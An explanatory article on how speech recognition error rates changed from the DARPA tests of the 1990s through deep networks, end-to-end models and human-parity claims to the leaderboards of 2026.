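| Kind of speech | Lowest word error rates |
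|---|---|
| Read queries to a naval database, 1,000 words | About 20%, then 3.6% roughly four years later (1991) |
| Read business news, unlimited vocabulary | 6.6% with a close microphone, about 24% with a cheap one (1995) |
| Radio and television news | 27% (1995 pilot), 16.2% (1997), 13.5% (1998) |
| Telephone conversations (Switchboard) | About 67% (1994), 43% (1996), about 20% (2001) |

Error rates fell on every kind of speech that was tested repeatedly, but at different speeds. They halved about every year and a half on the naval queries, in about three years on broadcast news, and about every four years on telephone calls. These rates are approximate because the recordings changed between tests.

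DARPA's programme managers usually moved researchers on to harder material once they had made good progress. The lowest error rate on the newest test therefore rose from 3.6% in 1991 to 67% in 1994, although recognisers had not become worse. Error rates also differed between types of telephone call. In an autumn 1997 test, the lowest error rate was 35% on Switchboard-type calls, in which strangers discussed a set topic, and 54% on calls to family and friends.

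Telephone speech is difficult partly because people speak differently when they are not reading. In an experiment that Lippmann describes, people held a conversation and later read a transcript of it aloud. A recogniser had an error rate of 52.6% on the conversation and 28.8% on the reading. Recording conditions matter too, as the two results for business news show. Price (1998), in *Speech Trends and Predictions, or Do We Need Text?*, described recognisers as reasonably good with careful speakers in fairly quiet places, but found that even minor noise could make them much worse.

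Meetings combine these difficulties because several people talk spontaneously, often at once and far from the microphone. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists meeting tests in 2002, 2005, 2006, 2007 and 2009. The last telephone speech test it lists was in October 2004.

### How far behind people were the machines?

Lippmann compared the lowest published error rates for machines with those for human listeners. Machines often made more than ten times as many errors.

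| Material | People | Machines | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of digits | 0.009% | 0.72% | 80 |
| Spoken letters | 1.6% | 5% | 3 |
| Naval queries, with a grammar to help the machine | 0.1% | 3.6% | 36 |
| Little or no help from context | 2% | 17% | 9 |
| Read news with added car noise | About 1% | 12.8% | 13 |
| Telephone conversations | 4% | 43% | 11 |

The comparison favours both the machines and the humans. Engineers tuned each recogniser for its own test, so no single one achieved all the machine results. The human listeners were often highly motivated, could replay the recordings and had their spelling corrected. A separate study with less careful listeners found a smaller gap: native speakers had an error rate of 2.6% on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, while three recognisers averaged 12.6%. The gap was large in every case, but "ten times" is only a rough figure.

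The row with little or no context is important for Pierce's argument. Listeners heard nonsense such as "The cuff golf told the hold dive", where knowledge of the world was no help, and still got 98% of the inserted words right. The machine figure, a 17% error rate, comes from a recogniser that had to treat all 1,000 words of the naval vocabulary as equally likely at every point. With a grammar, its error rate was 3.6%. People could identify words quite well from sound alone, whereas the machines relied heavily on guessing. Lippmann therefore recommended better modelling of the sounds themselves, and better handling of noise and spontaneous speech.

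Machines were also worse than people at predicting words. In a game of guessing the next word of a sentence, people's perplexity was lower than that of trigram models by a factor of three or more. Pierce was therefore right that knowledge of language helps, but he underestimated how much people get from the sound.

Researchers disagreed about how far machines lagged behind humans and what it would take to catch up. In *Speech recognition technology* (1995), the introduction to a conference session, Levinson describes two papers in which researchers put machine error rates at only about ten times human rates and expected small improvements to close the gap. Levinson thought machines were much further behind and that the field needed a revolution in its thinking.

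### Fortner's case against speech recognition

Fortner wrote that accuracy on conversational speech "topped out at 80%" in 2001, whereas people can reach 98%. He attributed earlier progress mainly to faster computers and more text, and claimed that by 2001 adding more of either no longer helped. He also cited Carnegie Mellon researchers who had found the situation unchanged in 2006. DARPA had moved its money elsewhere, and NIST had stopped testing conversational speech.

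He thought other approaches to language were stuck too. One expert estimated that programs for analysing grammar were only about 80% accurate on ordinary text. Microsoft's MindNet project had tried to work out which meaning a word had in a sentence by tracing connections between dictionary definitions, but the company shelved it in 2005.

Fortner then extended the argument to AI in general. Alan Turing had suggested in 1950 that researchers might give a machine good sense organs and teach it to understand and speak English. Speech recognition was supposed to be a step towards intelligence. By 2009, according to Fortner, leading speech researchers were proposing to imitate the way people process language, which suggested to him that they needed artificial intelligence first. He thought the failure of speech recognition had left a gap in the progression Kurzweil expected, from recognising print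 and speech to intelligent machines.

Readers quickly found problems with his evidence. In the comments on EconLog (2010), Mark Bahner pointed out that Fortner had reproduced only the Switchboard curve from NIST's chart, which ended in 2002. A flat line from 2001 could therefore cover only about a year. Another curve for conversational speech continued to 2004 and still showed improvement. NIST's dates support Bahner, since they include tests of English telephone speech in spring 2003 and October 2004. Fortner had written that NIST last tested conversational speech in 2002.

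Bahner was less convincing when he wrote that he was sure much faster computers with more memory would improve recognition dramatically. The 1998 broadcast news results suggest that they might not. Another reader, on the programming site that published *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?*, disputed the figure for grammar programs and quoted language researchers who put the best ones at 88–95%.

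Other readers objected that Fortner had overlooked the software people used for dictation. One commenter on EconLog accepted that recognition for arbitrary speakers had levelled off in 2001, but said that programs trained to a single voice worked amazingly well. A commenter on Neatorama's *Rest in Peas* reported that "voice-writers", who speak to a computer, were replacing stenographers in court. Nuance, which then sold NaturallySpeaking, claimed that version 9 could reach 99% accuracy without any training, but admitted that results varied with the speaker and the sound quality. A page of 300 words contains about 3 errors at 99% accuracy and 60 at 80%, so a user could be satisfied with dictation software even while recognition of conversational speech remained far from solved.

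Fortner also mixed up these two tasks in his history of the early products. He went from the vocabularies of 1980s dictation software to a recognition accuracy that was "90% wrong in 1993". That can hardly describe read speech, because research systems had reached a 3.6% error rate on it by 1991, at least with a vocabulary of 1,000 words.

### Accuracy, testing and funding

The slowdown in accuracy was real to some extent. No recogniser came close to human performance on spontaneous speech, and researchers knew it. Jelinek said in 2009 that they were still "very far from solving the problems". Extra computing and text were producing diminishing returns because of how trigrams and search work. But the evidence that progress stopped completely in 2001 consists of about a year of flat results on one test and the Carnegie Mellon check of 2006. The improvement up to 2004 on NIST's other conversational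 curve is evidence against a complete stop.

The change in testing mainly explains the apparent plateau from 2005 until 2010. In those years, NIST tested transcription only on meetings, which were too different from telephone calls to continue the old curve. Its chart therefore had no recent telephone results in 2010, and readers could easily have thought that progress had stopped when only the data had. The NIST record shows no plateau for dictation by one speaker into a good microphone.

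Funding probably mattered mostly through its effect on testing. The telephone tests continued for more than two years after accuracy had supposedly flattened, so sponsors did not abandon the problem at once. In 2006, according to its *Benchmark Tests*, NIST started evaluating translation and the search for spoken terms in recordings, which use speech recognition for other purposes. Less money for conversational speech may also have meant fewer attempts at new methods. In May 2009, *Research Developments and Directions in Speech Recognition and Understanding, Part 1* set out to identify promising ideas, especially ones that had lacked money or attention. Nobody can say how much those ideas would have improved accuracy if researchers had pursued them earlier.

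The price of computing fell a hundredfold while errors on telephone calls only halved, which is evidence against the belief that cheaper computing brings human abilities by itself. But Fortner's conclusion about AI also required him to assume that accurate transcription depends on understanding, and that the failure of one statistical method showed what machines in general could not do. Lippmann's nonsense sentences had already cast doubt on the first assumption in 1997. The tests could not establish the second, because nearly all the leading systems in them used the same method.

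## What made speech recognition improve again after 2010?

In 2010, the year of Fortner's essay, researchers showed that a deep neural network could score sounds much better than the statistical method then used in nearly every leading recogniser. Between 2011 and 2021, neural recognisers' lowest error rate on the standard Switchboard test fell from 16.1% to 4.3%. During that period, researchers also replaced the rest of the classical design and began training recognisers on far more speech than anyone could transcribe by hand.

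### Deep networks for scoring sounds

By the 2000s, the acoustic model of a typical recogniser used a Gaussian mixture for each state of the hidden Markov model. The mixture is a weighted sum of bell curves that estimates how probable a set of acoustic measurements is in that state. Gaussian mixtures are easy to fit, but they can be very inefficient, as Hinton, Deng and colleagues explain in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (2012). For example, a centre and a radius are enough to describe the surface of a sphere, but covering it with bell curves takes a great many of them. The paper argues that speech also has a simple underlying structure, because a speaker produces it by varying a fairly small number of quantities.

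Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a neural network and kept the rest of the recogniser unchanged. The network took in eleven slices of sound at a time, together covering about a tenth of a second, and passed them through seven hidden layers of 2,048 units each. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The last layer gave a probability for each of roughly 9,300 states.

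A hidden Markov model needs the probability of the sound given the state, whereas the network estimates the probability of the state given the sound. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

P(sound given state) = P(state given sound) × P(sound) / P(state)

P(sound) again doesn't affect the choice, so the program divides the network's output by how common the state is. The pronunciation dictionary, the language model and the search work as before.

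To train the network, the researchers needed the correct state for every slice. They got this from an older Gaussian recogniser, which lined up the recordings with their transcripts. They then trained the network one layer at a time on the sound alone, a step called pretraining. Finally, they used backpropagation, which slightly adjusts every weight to make the correct state more probable.

The network lowered the error rate from 27.4% to 18.5% on a set of calls from a 2003 test, and from 23.6% to 16.1% on the Switchboard calls from a 2000 test, which became the field's usual benchmark. Seide (2013), in *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, reported that two more years of work had increased the reduction to over 40%, and called it arguably the largest gain any single technique had brought to the field.

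These comparisons are with a fairly plain Gaussian system that did not adapt to individual speakers. The best older systems were much better. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) reports error rates of 19.3% for the University of Cambridge's system in 2000 and 15.2% for IBM's winning entry in a 2004 government evaluation. The 2004 figure may come from different recordings, but it suggests that the first deep network roughly matched but did not beat the best Gaussian systems. Its advantage was a much simpler, single-pass procedure, which left a lot of room for improvement.

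Hinton and colleagues, from research groups at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, reported results on five tasks. Neural networks reduced errors on all five: by a third on telephone calls, 23% on Google's voice input, 16% on spoken Bing searches (counting errors by sentence), 9% on YouTube videos and 7% on broadcast news. The baseline system for broadcast news already adapted extensively to speakers, which may be one reason the network improved on it less.

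### From sound directly to text

These recognisers are called hybrids because they put a neural network inside the classical design. They still need a pronunciation dictionary and another recogniser to label every slice before training. An end-to-end model needs neither and uses a single network that takes in sound and outputs letters or pieces of words. It trains on just recordings and their transcripts.

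A transcript does not specify when each letter occurs. One way to deal with this, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), is to add up the probabilities of all the possible timings. For each slice, the network gives a probability to every letter and to a "blank", which stands for no new letter. A path is one choice of symbol per slice. The program turns a path into text by merging repeated letters and then deleting the blanks. With three slices, five paths spell "hi". The table shows the probability of each path if h, i and the blank have probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 in the first slice, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 in the second, and 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 in the third.

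| Path | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| h, h, i | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.108 |
| h, i, i | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 | 0.144 |
| blank, h, i | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.054 |
| h, blank, i | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.108 |
| h, i, blank | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3 | 0.072 |
| All paths that spell "hi" | | 0.486 |

Training adjusts the weights to raise the total, 0.486, so nobody has to tell the network which slice contains the h.

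The other common solution uses an encoder and a decoder. The encoder converts the recording into a series of vectors, and the decoder writes the transcript one word piece at a time. Before each piece, the decoder calculates how much weight to give to each part of the recording, a mechanism called attention. Training raises the probability of each correct piece, given the sound and the pieces before it:

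P(transcript given sound) = P(w₁ given sound) × P(w₂ given w₁, sound) × P(w₃ given w₁, w₂, sound) × …

The decoder learns which part of the recording to attend to as a by-product of training, because weighting the wrong part makes the correct piece of text harder to predict.

End-to-end models did not outperform hybrid systems at first. Baidu's Deep Speech, a CTC system from 2014, had an error rate of 12.6% on Switchboard after training on about 2,000 hours of calls, while an IBM hybrid of the same year reached 10.4% with about 300 hours. End-to-end models seemed to need a lot of data because they have to learn pronunciation and spelling from the recordings themselves. With only the 300 hours, Deep Speech had an error rate of 25.9% according to *WER are we?*, an open list of published results, though that test apparently also included calls between friends and family.

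Tüske, Saon and colleagues (2020), in *Single headed attention based sequence-to-sequence model*, overturned this belief. Their encoder-decoder reached 6.4% with the 300 hours and set a record of 4.7% with 2,000 hours. The main change was in training. They sped up and slowed down the recordings, mixed in noise from other calls, and used SpecAugment, which hides random bands of frequency and stretches of time. The network couldn't simply memorise the recordings because it never received exactly the same version twice.

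Acoustic and language models remained partly separate. With 300 hours of speech, adding a separate language model lowered the error rate from 7.6% to 6.4%. With 2,000 hours, adding one lowered the rate only from 4.8% to 4.7%, probably because the main network had already learned most of what the language model could add. The language model was trained largely on transcripts of the same calls.

### Unlabelled speech and web audio

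Transcribing conversations by hand is expensive, but recordings without transcripts are plentiful. Self-supervised learning uses these recordings to train the network on a task that needs no transcript. In wav2vec 2.0, which Facebook researchers published in 2020, the program hides parts of a recording, and the network must pick the correct representation of each hidden part from a set of decoys. To do this well, it has to learn which sounds tend to occur together. Engineers then train it further on a much smaller set of transcribed speech.

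Pretraining on unlabelled speech brought little benefit in early experiments. Hinton and colleagues describe a test on Bing searches in which more unlabelled audio raised the share of correct sentences only from 69.6% to 69.8%, while the same amount of transcribed audio raised it to 71.7%. That test added only about 24 hours of audio, but later projects used 60,000 hours and had better results. *WER are we?* includes a 2019 system for recorded audiobooks whose error rate fell from 5.2% to 4.1% on the harder recordings, and from 2.3% to 2.0% on the clearer ones, when its developers added that much unlabelled speech. HuBERT, a 2021 self-supervised model that also used 60,000 hours, reached 2.9% on the harder recordings and 1.8% on the clearer ones.

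OpenAI took a different approach with Whisper, released in 2022. It trained an ordinary encoder-decoder to reproduce the existing transcripts of 680,000 hours of web audio, 340 times as much speech as the usual Switchboard training set. Many of the transcripts are imperfect, but the recordings cover a wide range of voices, languages and recording conditions. The aim was a recogniser that works on unfamiliar recordings without further training, which a Switchboard score does not measure.

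### Recognisers built on large language models

Several recognisers of 2025 and 2026, such as Qwen3-ASR and Kimi-Audio, attach an audio encoder to a large language model. The encoder turns speech into vectors that the language model can process like words, and the language model writes the transcript. The language model has knowledge from far more text than any collection of transcripts contains, and it can use what people said earlier in a conversation. Pierce insisted in 1969 that listeners depend on this kind of knowledge.

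*Bi-directional Context-Enhanced Speech Large Language Models for Multilingual Conversational ASR* (2025) describes a system that transcribes each utterance separately, then transcribes it again using the surrounding conversation as context. Trained on 1,500 hours of speech, it had an average error rate of 13.56% across eleven languages. A version trained on 6,000 hours but without context scored 13.63%. On average, context therefore made up for a fourfold difference in data, but in Spanish the version with more data still did better, at 10.0% against 10.6%.

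A language model can also write fluent text that nobody said. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) compares recent recognisers on speech that switches between English and Yoruba. In one sentence, Kimi-Audio was the only one of six systems to get the English word "chalkboard" right, while others wrote "chopboard" or "chopper". But on another recording it repeated a short phrase so many times that its word error rate reached 439%. Models like Kimi-Audio also often translated or summarised the Yoruba instead of transcribing it.

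The newer designs also still have some of the older difficulties. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) reports that most of the recent open-weight recognisers tested on 129 hours of simulated customer calls made the fewest errors when people had marked the boundaries between utterances.

### Switchboard records from 2011 to 2021

The table gives the lowest published error rates on the Switchboard calls from the 2000 test. The figures for 2013 and June 2016 and the last two for 2017 come from *WER are we?*. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reports the 5.8%, and *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) reports the 5.5%. The final record comes from *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* (Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury, 2021).

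| Published | System | Training speech | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Seide and colleagues, hybrid, one pass | About 300 hours | 16.1% |
| 2013 | Hybrid with a convolutional network | Not listed | 11.5% |
| 2014 | IBM, hybrid with two kinds of network | About 300 hours | 10.4% |
| May 2015 | Saon and colleagues, hybrid | About 2,000 hours | 8.0% |
| June 2016 | IBM, hybrid | About 2,000 hours | 6.6% |
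| October 2016 | Xiong and colleagues, combined hybrids | About 2,000 hours | 5.8% |
| March 2017 | IBM, hybrid | About 2,000 hours | 5.5% |
| August 2017 | Microsoft, hybrid with a better language model | About 2,000 hours | 5.1% |
| December 2017 | CAPIO, combined hybrids | About 2,000 hours | 5.0% |
| January 2020 | Tüske and colleagues, end-to-end | About 2,000 hours | 4.7% |
| May 2021 | Tüske and colleagues, four end-to-end models combined | About 2,000 hours | 4.3% |

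Apart from differences in training speech, several of the later systems combine the output of multiple recognisers, which takes more computing. CAPIO's best single recogniser had a word error rate of 5.6%, against 5.0% for the combination. The test is also small, with 40 speakers and about 21,400 words, so the gap between 5.1% and 5.0% is about 21 words.

Tüske and colleagues warn that most of the test speakers also appear in the training recordings and that they tuned their 2021 system on the test itself. The system still had the best published result when Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) rescored it in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*. With corrected transcripts and more lenient rules, its word error rate was 2.3%.

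### Method, data and hardware

The breakthrough of 2011 did not come from more training data. The Switchboard recordings had been available since the 1990s, and the neural network and the Gaussian baseline were trained on the same 309 hours of speech. Hinton and colleagues list the results of intermediate versions, which show where the improvement came from.

| Acoustic model | Training speech | Switchboard error rate |
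|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 309 hours | 23.6% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 309 hours | 26.0% |
| The same, with five extra slices on each side | 309 hours | 22.4% |
| Network with seven hidden layers | 309 hours | 17.1% |
| The same, with better labels for the slices | 309 hours | 16.4% |
| The same, without its smallest weights | 309 hours | 16.1% |
| Gaussian mixtures, with speaker adaptation and several passes | 2,000 hours | 17.1% |

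The largest improvement came from adding layers. A network with seven layers had an error rate 5.3 points lower than a network with one, although both had about 45 million weights. Pretraining, which had attracted much of the attention, accounted for less than one point. The last row shows that the old method could reach almost as low an error rate, but it needed more than six times as much speech and a far more complicated procedure.

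Speech recognition also improved after 2011 when the amount of training speech stayed roughly constant. Among systems trained on the 300-hour collection, the best error rate fell from 16.1% in 2011 to 10.4% in 2014, 6.4% in January 2020 and 5.0% in 2021. On the calls from the 2003 test, which the 2021 team did not use for tuning, it fell from 18.5% to 6.0%. The language models of 2011 and 2021 were also trained on similar text, mostly transcripts of telephone calls. So 11.1 of the 11.8 percentage points between the first and last records in the Switchboard table required no additional recordings.

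More data still helps, but how much depends on the recogniser and the test. In 2021, going from 300 to 2,000 hours of training data lowered the error rate by 0.7 points on Switchboard and 0.1 on the 2003 calls, but by 3.2 points on calls to friends and family, from 10.0% to 6.8%. The smaller collection consists of calls between strangers on set topics, so a recogniser trained only on those calls is less suited to other kinds. In 2020, before the latest improvements in training, the larger collection and a larger network had together lowered the error rate on Switchboard by 1.7 points, and Tüske and colleagues concluded that "nothing is more useful than more data".

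More text also helped. In 2015, Saon and colleagues cut the error rate from 9.3% to 8.0%, mostly by improving the language model and training it on more text. A wider search accounted for 0.1 to 0.2 points of the reduction. All the later records in the table used about the same 2,000 hours of speech, although Saon and colleagues had expected that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more training data.

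Hardware is the hardest factor to isolate, since no study has trained 2021 methods on 2011 computers. The 2020 experiments offer a partial comparison. With the 300 hours and no separate language model, a network with 28.5 million weights had an error rate of 9.4%, and one ten times as large had 7.6%. Removing SpecAugment from the larger network raised its error rate to 9.1%, so this one training technique reduced errors nearly as much as a tenfold increase in size. A year later, the same team got 6.0% from a network with 57 million weights, compared with 6.4% from its predecessor with 280 million.

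Better methods can therefore substitute for computing power, but developing them also requires it. Training the 280-million-weight network took 32 graphics processors almost four days. A single processor would have taken about four months, too long for a team that wants to try dozens of variations. Dividing the improvement into percentages for hardware, data and method would be misleading, because nobody could have developed the most helpful methods without fast machines.

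### Did hardware make an old idea workable?

Around 1990, researchers had already had some success using neural networks to predict the states of hidden Markov models. According to Hinton and colleagues, neither the hardware nor the algorithms of the time were good enough to train networks with many layers on a lot of data. Networks with one hidden layer did not improve on Gaussian mixtures by enough to replace them. Researchers mainly used these networks to supply additional inputs to Gaussian systems.

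This history suggests that growth in computing power can have little effect on the record error rate until it passes a threshold. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an established method has an error rate of 24%, which falls by half a point with every tenfold increase in computing, while a rival method starts at 40% and falls by 6 points with each increase. The record would improve by only half a point per tenfold increase until the rival overtook the established method, after about three such increases, and then by 6 points per increase.

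| Computing power | Established method | Rival method | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 40% | 24% |
| 10 | 23.5% | 34% | 23.5% |
| 100 | 23% | 28% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 22.5% | 22% | 22% |
| 10,000 | 22% | 16% | 16% |

Both methods improve steadily, but the best result stays nearly flat for a long time and then jumps. Extrapolating from the flat period misses the jump, and the hardware curve alone is not enough to predict when it will come.

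Several facts fit this explanation. Graphics processors made training deep networks 10 to 100 times faster, yet Hinton and colleagues still described training as a serious bottleneck. If computing became 10,000 times cheaper between 1997 and 2012, as the price records in the debate over Kurzweil's curve imply, then each day of training in 2012 would have taken 27 years on 1997 computers of the same price. Once trained, a deep network still needed 1.6 seconds to process one second of speech, which is too slow for live dictation. Simpler arithmetic on an ordinary processor cut this to 0.21 seconds, and a graphics processor cut it to 0.07.

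Much of the special preparation also turned out to be unnecessary. Once researchers knew that deep networks worked, they found they could train them from random starting weights if they chose the scale of those weights carefully and had plenty of transcribed speech. A lack of computing power is therefore a more plausible reason for the delay than the lack of a brilliant algorithm.

But the improvement also depended on ideas. The early networks predicted individual speech sounds, whereas the successful ones predicted thousands of states that take the neighbouring sounds into account. With those states as targets, even a network with two hidden layers and no pretraining could beat the best Gaussian systems. Gaussian recognisers had distinguished sounds by their neighbours for years, so in principle someone could have tried this with networks earlier. It would have taken a lot of computing,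 because the large output layer can account for most of such a network's computation. Hardware also limited the search for ideas. The researchers worked out their designs on a small collection of read sentences because large vocabularies needed too much computing to run many trials.

End-to-end models trailed hybrids in 2014 and led them in 2020. This looks like another threshold, but both faster chips and better training techniques contributed to it. Techniques such as SpecAugment accounted for much of the gain on the 300 hours of calls.

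Error rates also fell less abruptly than the threshold model predicts, although the method worth working on did change abruptly. Gaussian systems had kept improving until at least 2004, and the 2011 network did not clearly beat the best of them. After that, error rates took a decade to fall from 16.1% to 4.3%, through many separate improvements.

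## Do machines now transcribe speech as well as people do?

The best speech recognisers now make fewer errors than ordinary professional transcribers on Switchboard calls, and they are probably at least as accurate on most clear recordings of English. They can still get a third or more of the words wrong when people are talking in the background, when the speaker has one of some dialects, or when someone says a street name on its own. Researchers say a machine has reached "human parity" on a test when its error rate is no higher than that of human transcribers. Whether machines have reached it depends heavily on which transcribers they are compared with and how hard those transcribers try.

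### How Microsoft and IBM measured human transcribers

Microsoft claimed parity with human transcribers in October 2016. Its recogniser had an error rate of 5.8% on Switchboard and 11.0% on CallHome, a companion set of calls between friends and relatives. Until then, most researchers had quoted a human error rate of 4%, the figure in Lippmann's table, but Xiong and colleagues found that it rested only on a "personal communication", so they measured the rate themselves. Microsoft already sent dozens of hours of speech a week to a transcription company, and one week the researchers added the test calls without comment. One person typed each transcript from scratch, and a second listened again and corrected it. The corrected transcripts had error rates of 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, which were 0.1 and 0.3 percentage points higher than the machine's.

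IBM's researchers thought 5.9% was too high for the human error rate and hired another company, Appen, to repeat the measurement. Three transcribers worked independently, and a senior colleague checked each transcript. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* gives the transcribers' error rates before and after the check.

| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
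| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's recogniser, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's first transcriber | 6.1%, then 5.6% | 8.7%, then 7.8% |
| IBM's second transcriber | 5.3%, then 5.1% | 6.9%, then 6.8% |
| IBM's third transcriber | 5.7%, then 5.2% | 8.0%, then 7.6% |
| IBM's recogniser, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

IBM took its best transcriber as the standard and concluded that its recogniser had not reached parity. On Switchboard the gap was small. The recogniser made fewer errors than two of the three transcribers before the senior colleague checked their work, and still made fewer than one of them after the check. On CallHome all three people made far fewer errors than the recogniser, and IBM called parity there "a distant dream".

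Stolcke and Droppo (2017), who had both worked on Microsoft's system, explain in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* why the two companies' figures differ. Microsoft had measured routine commercial work, whereas IBM was looking for the limit of human accuracy. Appen knew about the experiment, picked people with good records and taught them the conventions of the reference transcripts. Its staff listened to the recordings roughly 12 to 18 times in all. IBM then chose the transcriber with the lowest error rate on the test itself, which makes human accuracy look slightly better than it is.

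Context probably explains most of the difference on CallHome. Microsoft's transcribers heard the same short, separate snippets as the machine, while IBM's could hear the whole conversation and get used to the speakers. Microsoft's transcribers left out "I" 73 times and "and" 59 times, compared with 20 and 18 times for IBM's best transcriber.

There is therefore no single human error rate for machines to beat. On similar calls from 2003, very careful transcribers disagreed with one another on 4.1% to 4.5% of words, and people who worked quickly disagreed on 9.6%. Microsoft's claim holds for Switchboard if the standard is routine professional work. Its recogniser's error rate was higher than that of IBM's best transcriber, by 0.7 percentage points on Switchboard (about 150 words in the whole test) and by 4.2 points on CallHome.

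Machines closed both gaps within a few years. Microsoft reached an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard in August 2017, and by 2021 an IBM recogniser had reached 6.8% on CallHome, the same as IBM's best human transcriber.

### Did the machine make the same mistakes as people?

Stolcke and Droppo found that Microsoft's recogniser mostly made mistakes similar to people's, which matching error rates alone would not show. It usually made more errors on speakers whom people also found difficult, with a correlation of 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome. Both made errors mainly on short words such as "and", "it" and "was".

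The one clear exception was that the recogniser wrote "uh-huh" in place of "uh" 29 times on Switchboard, while the transcribers did so 4 times. People say "uh" when they want to keep talking and "uh-huh" when they want the other person to continue, so a listener who follows the conversation rarely confuses them. The recogniser handled each utterance separately, without the rest of the conversation.

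The team also asked speech researchers at a conference to tell a professional's transcripts of the calls from a machine's. Participants saw both versions of an utterance beside the correct text and were right in 188 of 353 attempts, or 53%, which is not significantly better than chance. The machine's errors were hard to tell from a professional's even though it lacked the native speaker's knowledge that Pierce had argued a machine would need to take dictation.

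IBM also objected that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test appear in the training recordings, so a recogniser might have learned their voices. Stolcke and Droppo found that the machine's error rate was 5.9% on those 36 speakers and 7.5% on the other four. But the human transcribers, who had not trained on anybody's voice, showed nearly the same difference, 6.0% against 7.7%, because those four people were harder to understand. Four speakers are too few to rule out a small advantage from familiarity, but the data show no sign of a large one.

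### Errors in the answer key

By 2021 the lowest published error rate on Switchboard was 4.3%, and an increasing share of the remaining errors were in the reference transcripts. Faria and colleagues hired a linguist to correct the transcripts. Most of the corrections concerned contractions, because a script that came with the test had turned every "I'm" into "I am", whichever the speaker had said. Faria and colleagues also stopped counting some words against the recognisers, including hesitations ("um") and acknowledgements ("uh-huh").

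With the original files, they calculated an error rate of 4.6% for the record system, slightly above the published figure. Newer word-mapping rules lowered the rate to 4.4%, the corrected transcripts then lowered it to 2.7%, and the more lenient rules lowered it to 2.3%. The corrections therefore account for about 1.7 points of the 2.3-point drop, and the rule changes account for the rest.

They ran the same test on four paid human services, which received the full calls.

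| Transcriber | Word error rate | Share of written words that were correct | Price per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's research system | 2.3% | 98.1% | Not for sale |
| TranscribeMe, verbatim | 4.3% | 97.5% | $2.75 |
| Microsoft's commercial recogniser | 4.5% | 96.4% | $0.03 |
| Rev | 4.8% | 97.3% | $1.25 |
| cielo24 | 11.7% | 97.2% | $2.00 |
| TranscribeMe, first draft | 13.0% | 97.3% | $0.79 |

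The two worst results exaggerate human error. Those services did not label the speakers, so Faria and colleagues had to score them by a different method that could misplace overlapping speech. Most of their errors were also omissions. What the human transcribers wrote was about 97% correct in every case, but they often left out stutters and other words that carry little meaning, as many customers would prefer. The research system beat all four services on both measures, but it had the advantage of receiving the calls already cut into utterances. The commercial recogniser had a lower error rate than Rev, but more of the words it wrote were wrong.

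Errors in the answer key can make steady progress look like a plateau. Let e be a recogniser's real error rate and r the share of words that are wrong in the reference. If the two kinds of error rarely fall on the same word,

measured error rate ≈ e + r

so even a perfect recogniser scores r. The next table assumes that r is 2% and that engineers halve the real error rate in every period.

| Period | Real error rate | Measured error rate | Apparent improvement |
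|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 18% | |
| 1 | 8% | 10% | 44% |
| 2 | 4% | 6% | 40% |
| 3 | 2% | 4% | 33% |
| 4 | 1% | 3% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 17% |

The real error rate falls exponentially throughout, but someone who sees only the measured rate would conclude that progress is slowing to a stop. The same effect makes differences between recognisers look smaller. An older commercial product from IBM had 2.7 times as many errors as the research system when scored with the original Switchboard files, and 4.2 times as many with the corrected files and rules. The slow fall in the measured Switchboard error rate, from 5.1% in 2017 to 4.3% in 2021, therefore understates how much recognisers improved.

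### Error rates in 2026

Newer tests cover more kinds of speech. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public ranking of 86 recognisers, with results up to 27 March 2026. On short English clips from eight collections, including audiobooks, meetings and talks, a system from the AI company Cohere had the lowest average error rate, 5.42%, compared with 7.44% for OpenAI's Whisper Large v3. Longer recordings, including earnings calls and interviews, were harder. The lowest error rate on these was 7.32%, and Cohere's system scored 9.73%.

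Mistakes in the transcripts used as answer keys also affect these figures. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI products, checked parts of two of the same collections by hand. Its *AA-WER v2.0* (2026) reports that correcting the transcripts lowered the average recogniser's error rate by 3.5 percentage points on speeches in the European Parliament and by 5.6 points on earnings calls. The company dropped a third collection, of meetings, from its comparison because the transcripts had so many mistakes.

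After these corrections, the best error rates in February 2026 were 1.7% on the parliamentary speeches and 4.1% on earnings calls, in which speakers use technical terms and sometimes interrupt one another. The best rate was 1.6% on requests to voice assistants, which volunteers from 17 accent groups read aloud on their own devices. These requests count for half of the overall score, and the company keeps them private so that developers cannot train on them.

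The lowest overall error rate fell from 2.3% in February to 1.7% in November, when a system by Alibaba led Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*. Artificial Analysis changed its scoring rules in between, but the error rate of the February leader, ElevenLabs' Scribe v2, fell only to 2.2%, so most of the gain came from better recognisers. Live transcription is less accurate because the software has to choose words soon after they are spoken. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured error rates between 3.6% and 11.9% for live systems.

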